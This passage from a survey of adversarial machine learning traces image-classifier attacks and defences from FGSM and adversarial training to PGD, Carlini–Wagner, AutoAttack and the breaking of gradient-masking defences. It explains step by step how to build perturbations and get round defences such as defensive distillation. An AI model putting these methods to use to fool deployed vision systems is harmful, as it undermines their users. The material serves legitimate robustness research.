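"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested two other explanations on MNIST. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, so averaging several networks should remove them. An ensemble of twelve still misclassified 91.1% of them. The second was that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to tell classes apart. A model that also learned what digits look like still misclassified 97.5% of the adversarial examples made for it.

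### Training on the attack

Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into the training data. A small MNIST network trained this way misclassified fewer than 1.2% of ordinary test digits, compared with 1.6% for a similar network trained with only a penalty on large weights. But running L-BFGS for every example made larger experiments impractical.

With the fast gradient sign method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new examples at every training step, against the network as it was at that moment. They minimized

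½ L(θ, x, y) + ½ L(θ, x + ε sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)), y),

which gives the original and the altered image equal weight. This was an early form of adversarial training. The maxout network's error on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its average confidence in the remaining mistakes was still 81.4%. With a larger network, the error on unaltered digits also fell, from 1.14% without adversarial training to an average of 0.78%.

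Training on random noise of the same size did not help. The networks still misclassified 86.2% or 90.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the type of noise. This may be because random signs barely change the score, as in the linear example, and so rarely give the network a difficult image to learn from.

The 17.9% figure applies only to the attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues later found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large ε overfitted to those examples and had no robustness to an attack that takes many smaller steps. With a small ε, the loss was often linear enough that one-step examples were reasonable to train on.

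Researchers still use one-step training because it takes much less computation than training on multi-step attacks, but it can still fail suddenly. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. In one pass through the training data, its accuracy against a ten-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5%, though it still withstood the one-step attack. The training loss did not reveal the collapse, and accuracy on unaltered images rose. To prevent the collapse, Pan monitors accuracy against the ten-step attack and, when it drops, replaces the weights with a running average of their earlier values. This worked in every run, but only when combined with a training method designed to keep that average robust.

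### From pockets to broad regions

If the loss is nearly linear, δ will fool the network as long as it is large enough and points in roughly the same direction as the sign of the gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore expected adversarial examples to fill broad, continuous regions. When they moved an MNIST image along the fast gradient sign direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly with ε. Once the answer became wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε.

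Goodfellow and colleagues explained transfer in the same way. Networks that learn the same task end up with similar weights, so a direction that fools one tends to fool another. When a maxout network and a linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. The maxout network and an RBF network agreed in only 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that their explanation did not account for all the shared mistakes.

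Tabacof and Valle added random noise to adversarial images to test whether they were isolated points, in which case a little noise should have restored the correct label. Eliminating the wrong labels completely took noise considerably stronger than the original perturbation, so the adversarial regions were broad, though less stable than the regions around the unaltered images.

Tramèr and colleagues counted the independent directions in which an image can be attacked. Under the linear approximation, if the budget is k times the smallest successful perturbation, about k² mutually perpendicular directions succeed (up to the number of pixels). With an L_2 budget of 5 on MNIST, they found an average of 44 directions for one simple network, of which 25 also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2. They also constructed a version of MNIST on which adversarial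 examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, so different models often share weaknesses but do not always.

Later measurements support the linear account mainly for very small perturbations. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017), Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues found that the scores of an MNIST network responded almost linearly when ε was small. In both linear and deep models, the extra error caused by the fast gradient sign method grew roughly in proportion to ε. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) measures how linear a network is by how much accuracy it loses to this attack.

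Attacks that take several steps, however, work better than the fast gradient sign method, which takes only one. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for instance, kept 56% accuracy against one step but only 46% against twenty. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) raises this as an objection to the idea that the loss is linear throughout the L_∞ ball, since a single step would then already find the best perturbation.

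The regions may also be far more numerous than early work suggested. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes single perturbations that, when added to more than 100 different ImageNet photographs, make a network give each one a separately chosen wrong label. A simple model based on this result gives roughly 10¹⁰⁰ distinct high-confidence regions around each image. Each region can still extend in many directions, as Tramèr and colleagues found, but correcting the network's answer in one would leave an enormous number of others.

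## 2015–2018: the L_p ball becomes the standard threat model

By mid-2018, most researchers who proposed a defence for image classifiers tested it under the same rules. Gilmer and colleagues found these rules in well over fifty recent papers, many of which never stated them clearly. The attacker receives an image x with correct label y, drawn at random from the data, and may add any perturbation δ that satisfies

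‖δ‖_p ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The attack succeeds if f(x + δ) ≠ y. In the notation of the general attack problem, S(x) is the part of the L_p ball around x where every pixel value stays in range. For example, with a budget of 8 on the usual 0–255 scale, a pixel value of 100 can change to anything from 92 to 108, but a value of 250 can only change to between 242 and 255.

Because the starting image is drawn at random, robust accuracy under these rules is an average over typical images. An attacker who could choose the starting image would pick one that the network already gets wrong.

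### What each budget permits

An attack with an L_0 budget leaves bright or dark specks on an otherwise unchanged image. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values change.

With an L_∞ budget of 8/255, the attacker can brighten a whole photograph by about 3% or cover it with faint noise, but cannot turn even one white pixel black.

An L_2 budget lets the attacker make a few large changes or many small ones. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.5 is enough to change one value by half its range, 254 values by 8/255, or all 3,072 by about 2.3/255.

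### Why the label should survive

Researchers gave several reasons to expect that the ball would contain only meaning-preserving changes, and the reasons support very different budgets.

Goodfellow and colleagues based the tiny budget of their panda demonstration on the precision of the file format, arguing that a classifier should not react to changes too small for an 8-bit image to record. This argument does not depend on human eyesight, but they restricted it to problems with well-separated classes. If the task were to sort pictures by whether their average brightness exceeds some value, a tiny change could rightly move a picture from one class to the other. The argument also supports only a tiny budget, since an 8-bit image can record a change of 8/255. Networks can still fail very close to this limit, as Carlini and Wagner showed by making an ImageNet network misclassify images when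 they changed only the lowest-order bit of each pixel.

A second argument relies on what people can see. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) wrote that imperceptibly tiny perturbations "do not normally change the underlying class". If human judgement determines the correct label, two images that people cannot tell apart must have the same label. This argument justifies a whole ball only if every perturbation in it is invisible, including those that no attack has yet found. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no distance metric measures human perceptual similarity perfectly.

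In practice, researchers judged by eye whether a perturbation was small enough. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked an ImageNet network with L_∞ budgets from 2 to 128 on the 0–255 scale. Near the top of this range, the fast gradient sign method made images unrecognizable to people. They limited further experiments to budgets of at most 16, partly because people would see such perturbations as "a small noise (if perceived at all)" and partly because attacks already caused many errors within that limit. This standard is weaker than invisibility. If people can see the noise, the label is preserved only if they can still recognize the object, which has to be checked separately.

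The large budgets on MNIST can be justified because the pixels are nearly binary. If a blank pixel is 0 and an inked pixel is 1, a budget of 0.3 can raise a blank pixel to at most 0.3 and lower an inked pixel to at least 0.7, so rounding each value to 0 or 1 restores the original digit. This reasoning does not cover the grey pixels at the edges of a stroke, and it does not apply to photographs, because much of their content lies in intermediate brightness. It also fails once the budget exceeds 0.5, since the attacker can then turn every image into the same uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues noticed that an earlier paper had nevertheless reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7. Its network had been tested only with the fast gradient sign method, which did not find the grey image.

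Some researchers defended the L_p threat model more modestly, treating robustness within the ball as necessary but not sufficient. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call the model "highly limited" but consider it almost certain that a network that fails under it will also fail under more realistic ones. This follows if the realistic attacker can make every change in the ball, as someone who uploads an image file often can. It is less clear for someone who has to print a picture and show it to a camera, because that attacker cannot set each pixel value exactly. The claim also requires that changes within the ball preserve the correct label, because a network should change its answer if the altered image really shows something else.

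### Why researchers found it convenient

The main practical advantage of the norm ball was that researchers could test millions of altered images without anyone having to check them. Gilmer and colleagues describe the ball as a way to propagate labels. Once a person has labelled an image, every point within ε of it receives the same label. However, the balls around the labelled images fill only a small fraction of the space of possible inputs.

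Keeping an attack inside the ball is also easy. If a step takes δ outside the ball, the attacker projects it back, replacing δ with the nearest permitted perturbation. Projection onto the L_∞ ball cuts each entry back to the range from −ε to ε, and projection onto the L_2 ball shrinks the whole vector to length ε. With ε = 2, the perturbation (3, 0, −4) becomes (2, 0, −2) under L_∞ and (1.2, 0, −1.6) under L_2. There is no comparable formula for finding the nearest image that a person would still call a panda.

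Fixing the norm and budget made results comparable and gave critics a definite claim to refute. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues give the example of a defence claimed to withstand L_2 perturbations of up to 1.5. An attacker who gets past it with an L_2 perturbation above 1.5, even one that is small in L_∞, has learned something useful about the defence but has not refuted the claim.

Competitions depended on such rules. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organized for NIPS 2017 because new attacks and defences were hard to judge in isolation. For example, an attack might look strong only because its inventors had tested it on a badly implemented defence. The organizers ran every submitted attack against every submitted defence on 5,000 secret images. *CAAD 2018* (2018) gives the rules of a similar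 contest, in which the organizers picked an L_∞ budget between 4 and 16 (out of 255) when they ran the tests. They intended the limit to keep the distortions imperceptible.

Researchers also kept using L_p metrics because earlier work had used them. Carlini and Wagner did not judge which metric was best, and chose L_0, L_2 and L_∞ because most existing work used one of the three. Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, had intended L_p examples as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. By 2018 he and his co-authors thought that it had not.

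### Training against the worst case

Mądry and colleagues put attack and defence into a single formula, which became the usual statement of what a robust network should achieve:

minimize ρ(θ) over θ, where ρ(θ) = E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε ].

The maximum inside the brackets is the general attack problem described earlier, with an L_p ball as the set of permitted alterations. E is the average over images and labels drawn from the data. In the minimization, the defender looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. Mądry and colleagues trace such min-max problems in statistics to Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

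Earlier defences had mostly targeted particular attacks. A network with a worst-case loss close to zero would withstand every attack within the ball, including attacks nobody had invented yet. Mądry and colleagues' general formula allows any set of perturbations that captures how similar two images look to people. They used the L_∞ ball in their experiments and called for future work on better notions of similarity.

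For a linear classifier with two classes, the inner maximum has an exact solution, which Goodfellow and colleagues had already derived. If w·x + b is the score of the correct class minus the score of the other, the attacker can lower this difference by at most ε‖w‖₁, so the worst-case loss is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)).

In the toy classifier from the beginning, the difference is x₃ − x₁, so w = (−1, 0, 1) and ‖w‖₁ = 2. The image (4, 1, 6) has a difference of 2 and an ordinary loss of 0.13. With a budget of 1.1, the attacker can reduce the difference by 1.1 × 2 = 2.2, to −0.2, which raises the loss to 0.80. Ordinary training on this image would barely change the weights because the loss is already low, but training on the worst case would still change them considerably.

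Deep networks have no such formula. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues note in *RobustBench* (2020) that computing exact robust accuracy within an L_p ball is NP-hard even for single-layer networks. Mądry and colleagues' version of adversarial training therefore approximates the inner maximum with an attack called projected gradient descent and repeats the following loop.

1. Take a small batch of labelled training images.
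2. Move each image to a random point in its L_∞ ball.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, move every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and project the result back into the ball. Do this several times.
4. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images with their original labels.
5. Adjust the weights to lower that loss, and go on to the next batch.

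When the same image comes up again, the attack starts from a new random point and targets the updated network. Unlike the 2014 version by Goodfellow and colleagues, this training loop takes several attack steps per image and trains the network only on the altered images.

Step 4 needs justification because the worst perturbation changes when the weights do. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, provides it under suitable smoothness conditions. If a defender finds the worst perturbation, holds it fixed and computes the gradient there, a step against that gradient will lower the worst-case loss. Real networks do not meet the conditions, because their activation functions have kinks and the attack finds only an approximate maximum. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments, in which the adversarial loss fell steadily during training. They also ran the attack from 100,000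 random starting points on individual images and reached very similar losses each time, which suggested that a single run usually comes close to the highest loss that gradient methods can find.

Network size mattered more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A boundary that separates individual images may be simple, but one that also stays outside the cube around each image has to bend much more. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against the strong attack, some gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn to classify unaltered images in ordinary training. For CIFAR-10, they used a network with layers ten times wider than the standard version.

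| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| L_∞ budget | 0.3 | 8/255 |
| Attack used in training | 40 steps of 0.01 | 7 steps of 2/255 |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after ordinary training | 99.2% | 95.2% |
| Accuracy on unaltered images after adversarial training | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| Robust accuracy after adversarial training | 89.3% | 45.8% |

The robust accuracies are for the strongest attacks tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starting points on MNIST and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. A single fast gradient sign step cut the ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 6.4%. The robust MNIST network's accuracy dropped sharply soon after ε exceeded 0.3, the budget used in training. On CIFAR-10, the robust network was about eight percentage points less accurate on unmodified images than the ordinary one.

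Later researchers improved the CIFAR-10 figure with larger networks and much more data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, reached 74% robust accuracy under the same perturbation limit, measured against a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack. They trained on 300 million synthetic images and used a ten-step attack, so each training iteration took about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. They predicted from many smaller training runs that robust accuracy would level off near 90% regardless of computation.

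### The customary budgets

Croce and colleagues built a public leaderboard based on this convention. They set an L_∞ budget of 8/255 and an L_2 budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10, and an L_∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. They took these budgets from the literature, on the understanding that earlier researchers had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same".

The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow very different sets of images. The corners of the L_∞ cube, where every value changes by the full 8/255, have the L_2 length calculated earlier, about 1.74, which is three and a half times the L_2 budget of 0.5. Even a perturbation drawn at random from the cube has an L_2 length of about 1.0, so nearly all of the cube lies outside the L_2 ball. The L_2 ball also extends outside the cube, because it allows an attacker to change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L_∞ limit. Robust accuracy under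 one budget is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy under the other.

L_∞ and L_2 bounds can't be converted into each other by matching lengths. On MNIST, a perturbation at a corner of the L_∞ cube with ε = 0.3 has an L_2 length of 8.4. Yet Mądry and colleagues thought that L_2 perturbations of only 4.5 could confuse a person, presumably because an L_2 attack can concentrate its changes on the few strokes that distinguish one digit from another.

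The budgets also differ in how much anyone knew about their effect on people.

| Budget | Basis |
|---|---|
| MNIST, L_∞ of 0.25 to 0.3 | An argument about near-binary pixels, with the remark that people read such digits easily |
| MNIST, L_0 of 112 pixels | A test with 349 people |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ of 8/255 and L_2 of 0.5 | Convention |
| ImageNet, L_∞ of 4/255 | Convention |
| ImageNet, L_∞ of up to 16/255 | The researchers' own impression of the images |

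The L_0 figure comes from Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. Their attack turned selected MNIST pixels fully white, two at a time, until the network output a chosen wrong digit or 112 of the 784 pixels had changed. It succeeded 97% of the time, and successful attacks changed 32 pixels on average. The team then asked people on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which digits they saw. People correctly read 95% of the unaltered digits, 90% of those with up to 112 altered pixels, and 71% of those with more. Even here, the team had chosen the 112-pixel limit because raising it further hardly helped the attack, and only afterwards tested whether people could still read the digits.

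Mądry and colleagues reported no comparable test for 8/255, the most widely used budget. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that this budget is unrealistically large, because even simple algorithms can detect the altered images almost perfectly. But those algorithms rely on statistical traces in the pixels, which a person might not notice. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues tested people on images that had fooled their best network. They estimated that the original label no longer fits about 10% of the adversarial data, so people would score only about 90% on this benchmark. They had made the images by attacking a robust network, which is more likely to produce images that mislead people than attacking an ordinary one.

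## 2015–2026: attacks that follow the gradient, and the defences they broke

A weak attack makes a model look safer than it is, because measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on its true robust accuracy. From 2015 onwards, researchers built attacks that compute a new gradient after every change to the image. These attacks defeated many defences that had passed earlier tests.

### A few pixels at a time

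The saliency-map attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, which turns MNIST pixels white in pairs, chooses each pair from a table of derivatives. For every class j and pixel i, the table gives ∂z_j/∂x_i, the rate at which the class score z_j rises as the pixel brightens. For each pair of pixels p and q and a target class t, the attacker computes

a = ∂z_t/∂x_p + ∂z_t/∂x_q

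and b, which is the same sum added up over all the other classes. Brightening the pair helps if a is positive and b is negative. The attacker brightens the pair with the largest value of −ab, recomputes the table for the new image, and repeats.

Few single pixels meet both conditions. Papernot and colleagues give the example of a pixel that raises the target's score at a rate of 5 but also raises the other scores at a rate of 0.1. A second pixel lowers the other scores at a rate of 6 but also lowers the target's at a rate of 0.5. Neither pixel meets both conditions alone, but together they do so easily, with a = 4.5 and b = −5.9.

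Carlini and Wagner calculated that searching all pairs would require about 2³⁶ operations per step for a network that takes 299 × 299 colour images, so they counted the attack as failing on ImageNet.

### The distance to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, looked for the smallest L_2 perturbation that changes the network's answer to any other class. For a linear classifier with two classes, this has an exact solution. If f(x) = w·x + b is the score of the current class minus the score of the other, the shortest path to the boundary runs straight along w:

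δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖₂².

In the toy classifier from the beginning, f(x) = x₃ − x₁, so w = (−1, 0, 1). The image (4, 1, 6) has f(x) = 2 and ‖w‖₂² = 2, which gives δ = (1, 0, −1). The altered image (5, 1, 5) lies on the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across.

With more than two classes, the attacker computes the distance to each rival class's boundary and steps to the nearest one. The distance is the difference between the current class's score and the rival's, divided by the length of the difference between their gradients. In a deep network, these distances are estimates, because they come from a linear approximation of each score around the current image. DeepFool therefore recomputes the scores and gradients after each step and continues until the predicted class changes.

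Unlike the L-BFGS search of Szegedy and colleagues, DeepFool needs no constant to balance distance against loss. On one CIFAR-10 network, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image, while the L-BFGS search took more than 50, and it found slightly smaller perturbations. Its perturbations were also about five times smaller than those of the fast gradient sign method on the small datasets, and more than ten times smaller on ImageNet. This second comparison exaggerates DeepFool's advantage, because Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave the fast gradient sign method a single ε for all images. They made it large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, so most images received a larger perturbation than they needed.

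DeepFool is greedy and may miss the smallest perturbation. It also cannot aim at a chosen class in its original form.

### Carlini and Wagner's attack

Carlini and Wagner returned to the targeted problem of Szegedy and colleagues and tested seven loss functions and three ways of keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. Their L_2 attack solves

minimize ‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · g(x′), with x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1),

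where the attacker adjusts w, and

g(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ ).

The function g measures how far the target class t's score is below the highest score among the other classes. If the target is B, the toy image (4, 1, 6) has g = 7 − 5 = 2. With κ = 0, g falls to zero as soon as B's score equals the highest other score, and the search then only has to shrink the perturbation. A larger κ makes the attack continue until B's score is higher by κ.

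This loss uses the class scores instead of the softmax probabilities. When a network is confident, the target's probability is almost zero and barely changes with small changes in the image. For a loss based on that probability, Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A constant c large enough to start the search is then hundreds of thousands of times too large near the boundary, where the loss outweighs the distance term and the attack overshoots.

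Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the change of variables keeps pixel values within their limits for every w. Cutting off values outside the range would also do this, but a pixel that has gone far past the limit would then have a gradient of zero, so the gradient would not move it back.

The attack finds c by binary search, trying 20 values and taking up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. It then rounds every pixel to one of the 256 levels of an ordinary image file. The perturbation is so small that rounding can undo it. If that happens, the attack repairs it by adjusting one pixel value at a time.

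The L_0 and L_∞ norms needed different searches. For L_0, Carlini and Wagner start with every pixel free to change, run the L_2 attack, freeze the pixel that contributes least, and repeat until the attack fails. For L_∞, they penalize every entry above a threshold, and lower the threshold by 10% whenever all entries are below it. Penalizing only the largest entry makes the search swing back and forth between two nearly equal entries.

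The table compares the average perturbations on their own networks, with the easiest wrong class as the target.

| Norm | Earlier attack | MNIST: earlier / new | CIFAR-10: earlier / new |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_0 | Saliency map | 20 / 8.5 pixels | 20 / 5.9 pixels |
| L_2 | DeepFool | 2.11 / 1.36 | 0.85 / 0.17 |
| L_∞ | Repeated gradient sign steps | 0.14 / 0.13 | 0.0078 / 0.0092 |

The gains were large for L_0 and L_2, but for L_∞, repeating the gradient sign step did about as well, and slightly better on CIFAR-10.

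### Projected gradient descent

Kurakin and colleagues had introduced those repeated sign steps in 2016. Mądry and colleagues added a random starting point and made the method, under the name projected gradient descent, the standard attack for a fixed budget. Its update rule is

x_{n+1} = Π( x_n + α sign(∇ₓL(θ, x_n, y)) ),

where α is the step size and Π projects the result back into the permitted ball. Suppose an image has two pixels, both 0.5, and the attack starts from the image itself with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04. The gradient is positive for the first pixel and negative for the second at every step.

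| Step | After moving | After projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.54, 0.46) | (0.54, 0.46) |
| 2 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.58, 0.42) |
| 3 | (0.62, 0.38) | (0.60, 0.40) |

The third step leaves both pixels 0.12 away from their original values, so the projection cuts the change back to 0.1. The fast gradient sign method would have reached the same point, (0.60, 0.40), in one step. The small steps help only when the gradient changes along the way. If the sign for the second pixel flips after step 3, the next step moves to (0.64, 0.44), and the projection brings it back to (0.60, 0.44), which a single full-sized step cannot reach.

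Projected gradient descent needs only one gradient per step and no search for a constant, so it takes little enough computation to use in adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues ran it from random starting points. The runs reached similar losses even though they ended far apart, at perturbations nearly perpendicular to each other. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss, and called the method a universal "first-order adversary". They acknowledged that isolated points with a much higher loss might still exist.

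### Defensive distillation

Papernot and colleagues also proposed defensive distillation, which uses a softmax that divides every class score by a temperature T before computing the probabilities. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains a network at a high temperature, records its probabilities for the training images, and trains a second network of the same size on those probabilities instead of the hard labels. The defender then uses the second network at temperature 1.

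Defensive distillation at a temperature of 100 cut the success rate of the saliency-map attack on MNIST from 91% to 0.5%. Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (July 2016) that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method.

The same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed why the saliency-map attack had failed. A network trained at temperature 100 learns class scores about 100 times larger than usual, because the softmax divides them by 100 during training. At temperature 1, the scores are no longer reduced, so the softmax receives them at their full size.

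In the toy classifier, for example, the image (4, 1, 6) scores 7 for A and 5 for B, and the gradient of its loss is (0.12, 0, −0.12). If both scores are multiplied by 100, to 700 and 500, the probability of B becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. A 32-bit number cannot represent anything so small, so the computer rounds it to zero, and the gradient becomes (0, 0, 0). The multiplication doesn't change which score is larger, so the classifier still mistakes (7, 1, 2) for a B, but the attacker can no longer use the gradient to find that image. Making gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples is called gradient masking.

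Carlini and Wagner reduced the scores before the softmax and made two other small changes to the saliency-map attack. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing an average of 4.7% of the pixels. Their later attacks, which use the class scores directly, succeeded on every image under all three norms. The average L_2 perturbation on MNIST rose only from 1.76 to 2.2. The fast gradient sign method still failed after they had reduced the scores, and they could not explain why.

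### Other ways to hide a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences accepted at the ICLR 2018 conference. The designers of all nine claimed that their defences withstood white-box attacks, but gave no mathematical proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of these seven completely and one partially, within the budgets the defenders had chosen.

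Some defences process the image with a step that has no useful derivative. Suppose the toy classifier first rounds each pixel to a whole number. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero. But rounding barely changes the image, so when computing the gradient, an attacker can substitute a step that does nothing. For (4, 1, 6), this restores the gradient (0.12, 0, −0.12). Moving the first and third pixels by 1.6 each in that direction gives (5.6, 1, 4.4), which rounds to (6, 1, 4), and the classifier answers B. The attacker runs the real defence forwards and uses the substitute only when working backwards. Athalye and colleagues call this method backward pass differentiable approximation, and found that using the substitute in both directions worked much worse or not at all.

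Other defences transform the image at random, for example before each classification, so the gradient for one random draw may be wrong for the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradients over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformation. Some defences clean up the image with a long optimization before classifying it, and a gradient computed through all the steps can be close to zero or extremely large. The attacker can avoid this by searching only among images that the cleaning process leaves unchanged.

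Six of the seven defences were left with 9% accuracy or less, four of them with 0%. These figures exclude the adversarial training that some of the inventors had proposed adding. The seventh defence kept 55% accuracy on MNIST. The principle behind it gave no protection, but imperfections in its image generator caused the attack that should have worked in theory to fail.

The two defences without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training. The version by Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict its published claims. The other defence trained on adversarial examples made for an earlier model and kept 15% accuracy at half that budget.

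Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms of masking that a defender can check for. Multi-step attacks should do at least as well as single-step ones, and white-box attacks at least as well as black-box ones. Random sampling inside the ball should not find adversarial examples that the gradient search missed. The success rate should rise with the attack budget and reach 100% when the budget is unlimited, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. If any of these checks fails, the search is probably stuck. Passing all of them does not prove that a defence works, because they may not cover every kind of masking.

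### Attacks made for one defence

An adaptive attack is designed to defeat a particular defence. In 2017, hardly any researchers tested their defences this way, but by 2020 nearly all did. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined thirteen recent defences to see whether the change had helped. They reduced the accuracy of all thirteen below the published figures, and most of the defended networks did no better than undefended baselines.

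Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the sample was not random. But they fixed the list before they began and reported every result, and the inventors of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked.

Almost all of these defences had already been tested against adaptive attacks. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. Other attacks used the wrong loss function, so that even maximizing it perfectly might not have produced an adversarial example. Some inventors also claimed that their defence and adversarial training were stronger together, but many of these combinations turned out to be weaker than adversarial training alone. This can happen when the attack used in training often fails, because the network then doesn't get the examples it needs to learn from.

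One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. A small change in the image can change which outputs survive, so the network's scores change abruptly and the gradient carries little information, as the defence's inventors intended. When a loss was hard to differentiate, Tramèr and colleagues sometimes used black-box attacks, which do not need a gradient.

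The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the defences' inventors had tried, and used only known techniques. But no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

### AutoAttack

A month later, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, automated as much of the evaluation as they could. They blamed many failures of projected gradient descent on its fixed step size and its cross-entropy loss. Their package, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail.

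The first attack, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size as it runs, so that it explores the ball early and refines the result later. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole ball. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found so far has stopped rising. After each halving, it restarts from the best point it has found.

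The second attack uses the same search with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest class scores. For scores of 7, 5 and 1, with the first class correct, the loss is −(7 − 5)/(7 − 1) = −1/3. Scores of 700, 500 and 100 give the same value, so a defender cannot flatten this loss by inflating the scores, as defensive distillation did. AutoAttack uses a targeted version and aims at nine wrong classes in turn.

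The third attack, FAB, looks for a small perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, again trying nine target classes. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box method that sends up to 5,000 queries per image. It can succeed where masking has stopped the other three because it doesn't use gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. It found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers in all but two cases, and reduced the figure by more than 10% for 13 models. Much of the reduction came from the new search and loss. Across 43 models with L_∞ defences, average accuracy was 54.8% under the best standard version of projected gradient descent with cross-entropy, and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. Both attacks use only gradients, so robustness against projected gradient descent did not guarantee the robustness against every first-order attack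 that Mądry and colleagues had hoped for.

Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test for any new defence, not the ultimate attack, so it does not refute the warning that adaptive attacks are hard to automate. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) goes further by using a program to choose which attacks to combine, but the program still selects from a fixed set of existing attacks.

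### When a higher loss is not a better attack

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, describe another weakness of the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on the probability of the correct class. They used two attacks on one CIFAR-style image with ten possible labels, both within the usual budget of 8/255.

| | Correct class | Strongest wrong class | Loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First altered image | 30.3% | 20.2% | 1.196 | Attack fails |
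| Second altered image | 34.7% | 57.5% | 1.057 | Attack succeeds |

The first image has the higher loss but is still classified correctly, because its remaining probability is spread over many wrong classes and none of them is more probable than the correct one. This cannot happen with two classes, where any loss above 0.69 means the wrong class is more probable, but with ten classes the correct class can still be the most probable at a loss of almost 2.30.

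The attack by Liu and colleagues first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers those of the weaker wrong classes one by one so that the probability of the strongest wrong class can rise. They report that it beats earlier attacks that use the same amount of computation. Their criticism applies more to cross-entropy than to the losses of Carlini and Wagner or of Croce and Hein, which already compare the correct class with the strongest wrong class.

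Researchers have also asked whether the path of an attack reveals more than its final result. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, recorded every step of projected gradient descent, at a budget of 0.1, on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks, trained against budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, had almost the same average loss curves, as one would expect from their similar accuracy at that budget (73% and 75%). Their accuracy differed far more at a budget of 0.2, where the first kept 8% and the second 68%, but curves recorded at 0.1 would not be expected to show that difference.

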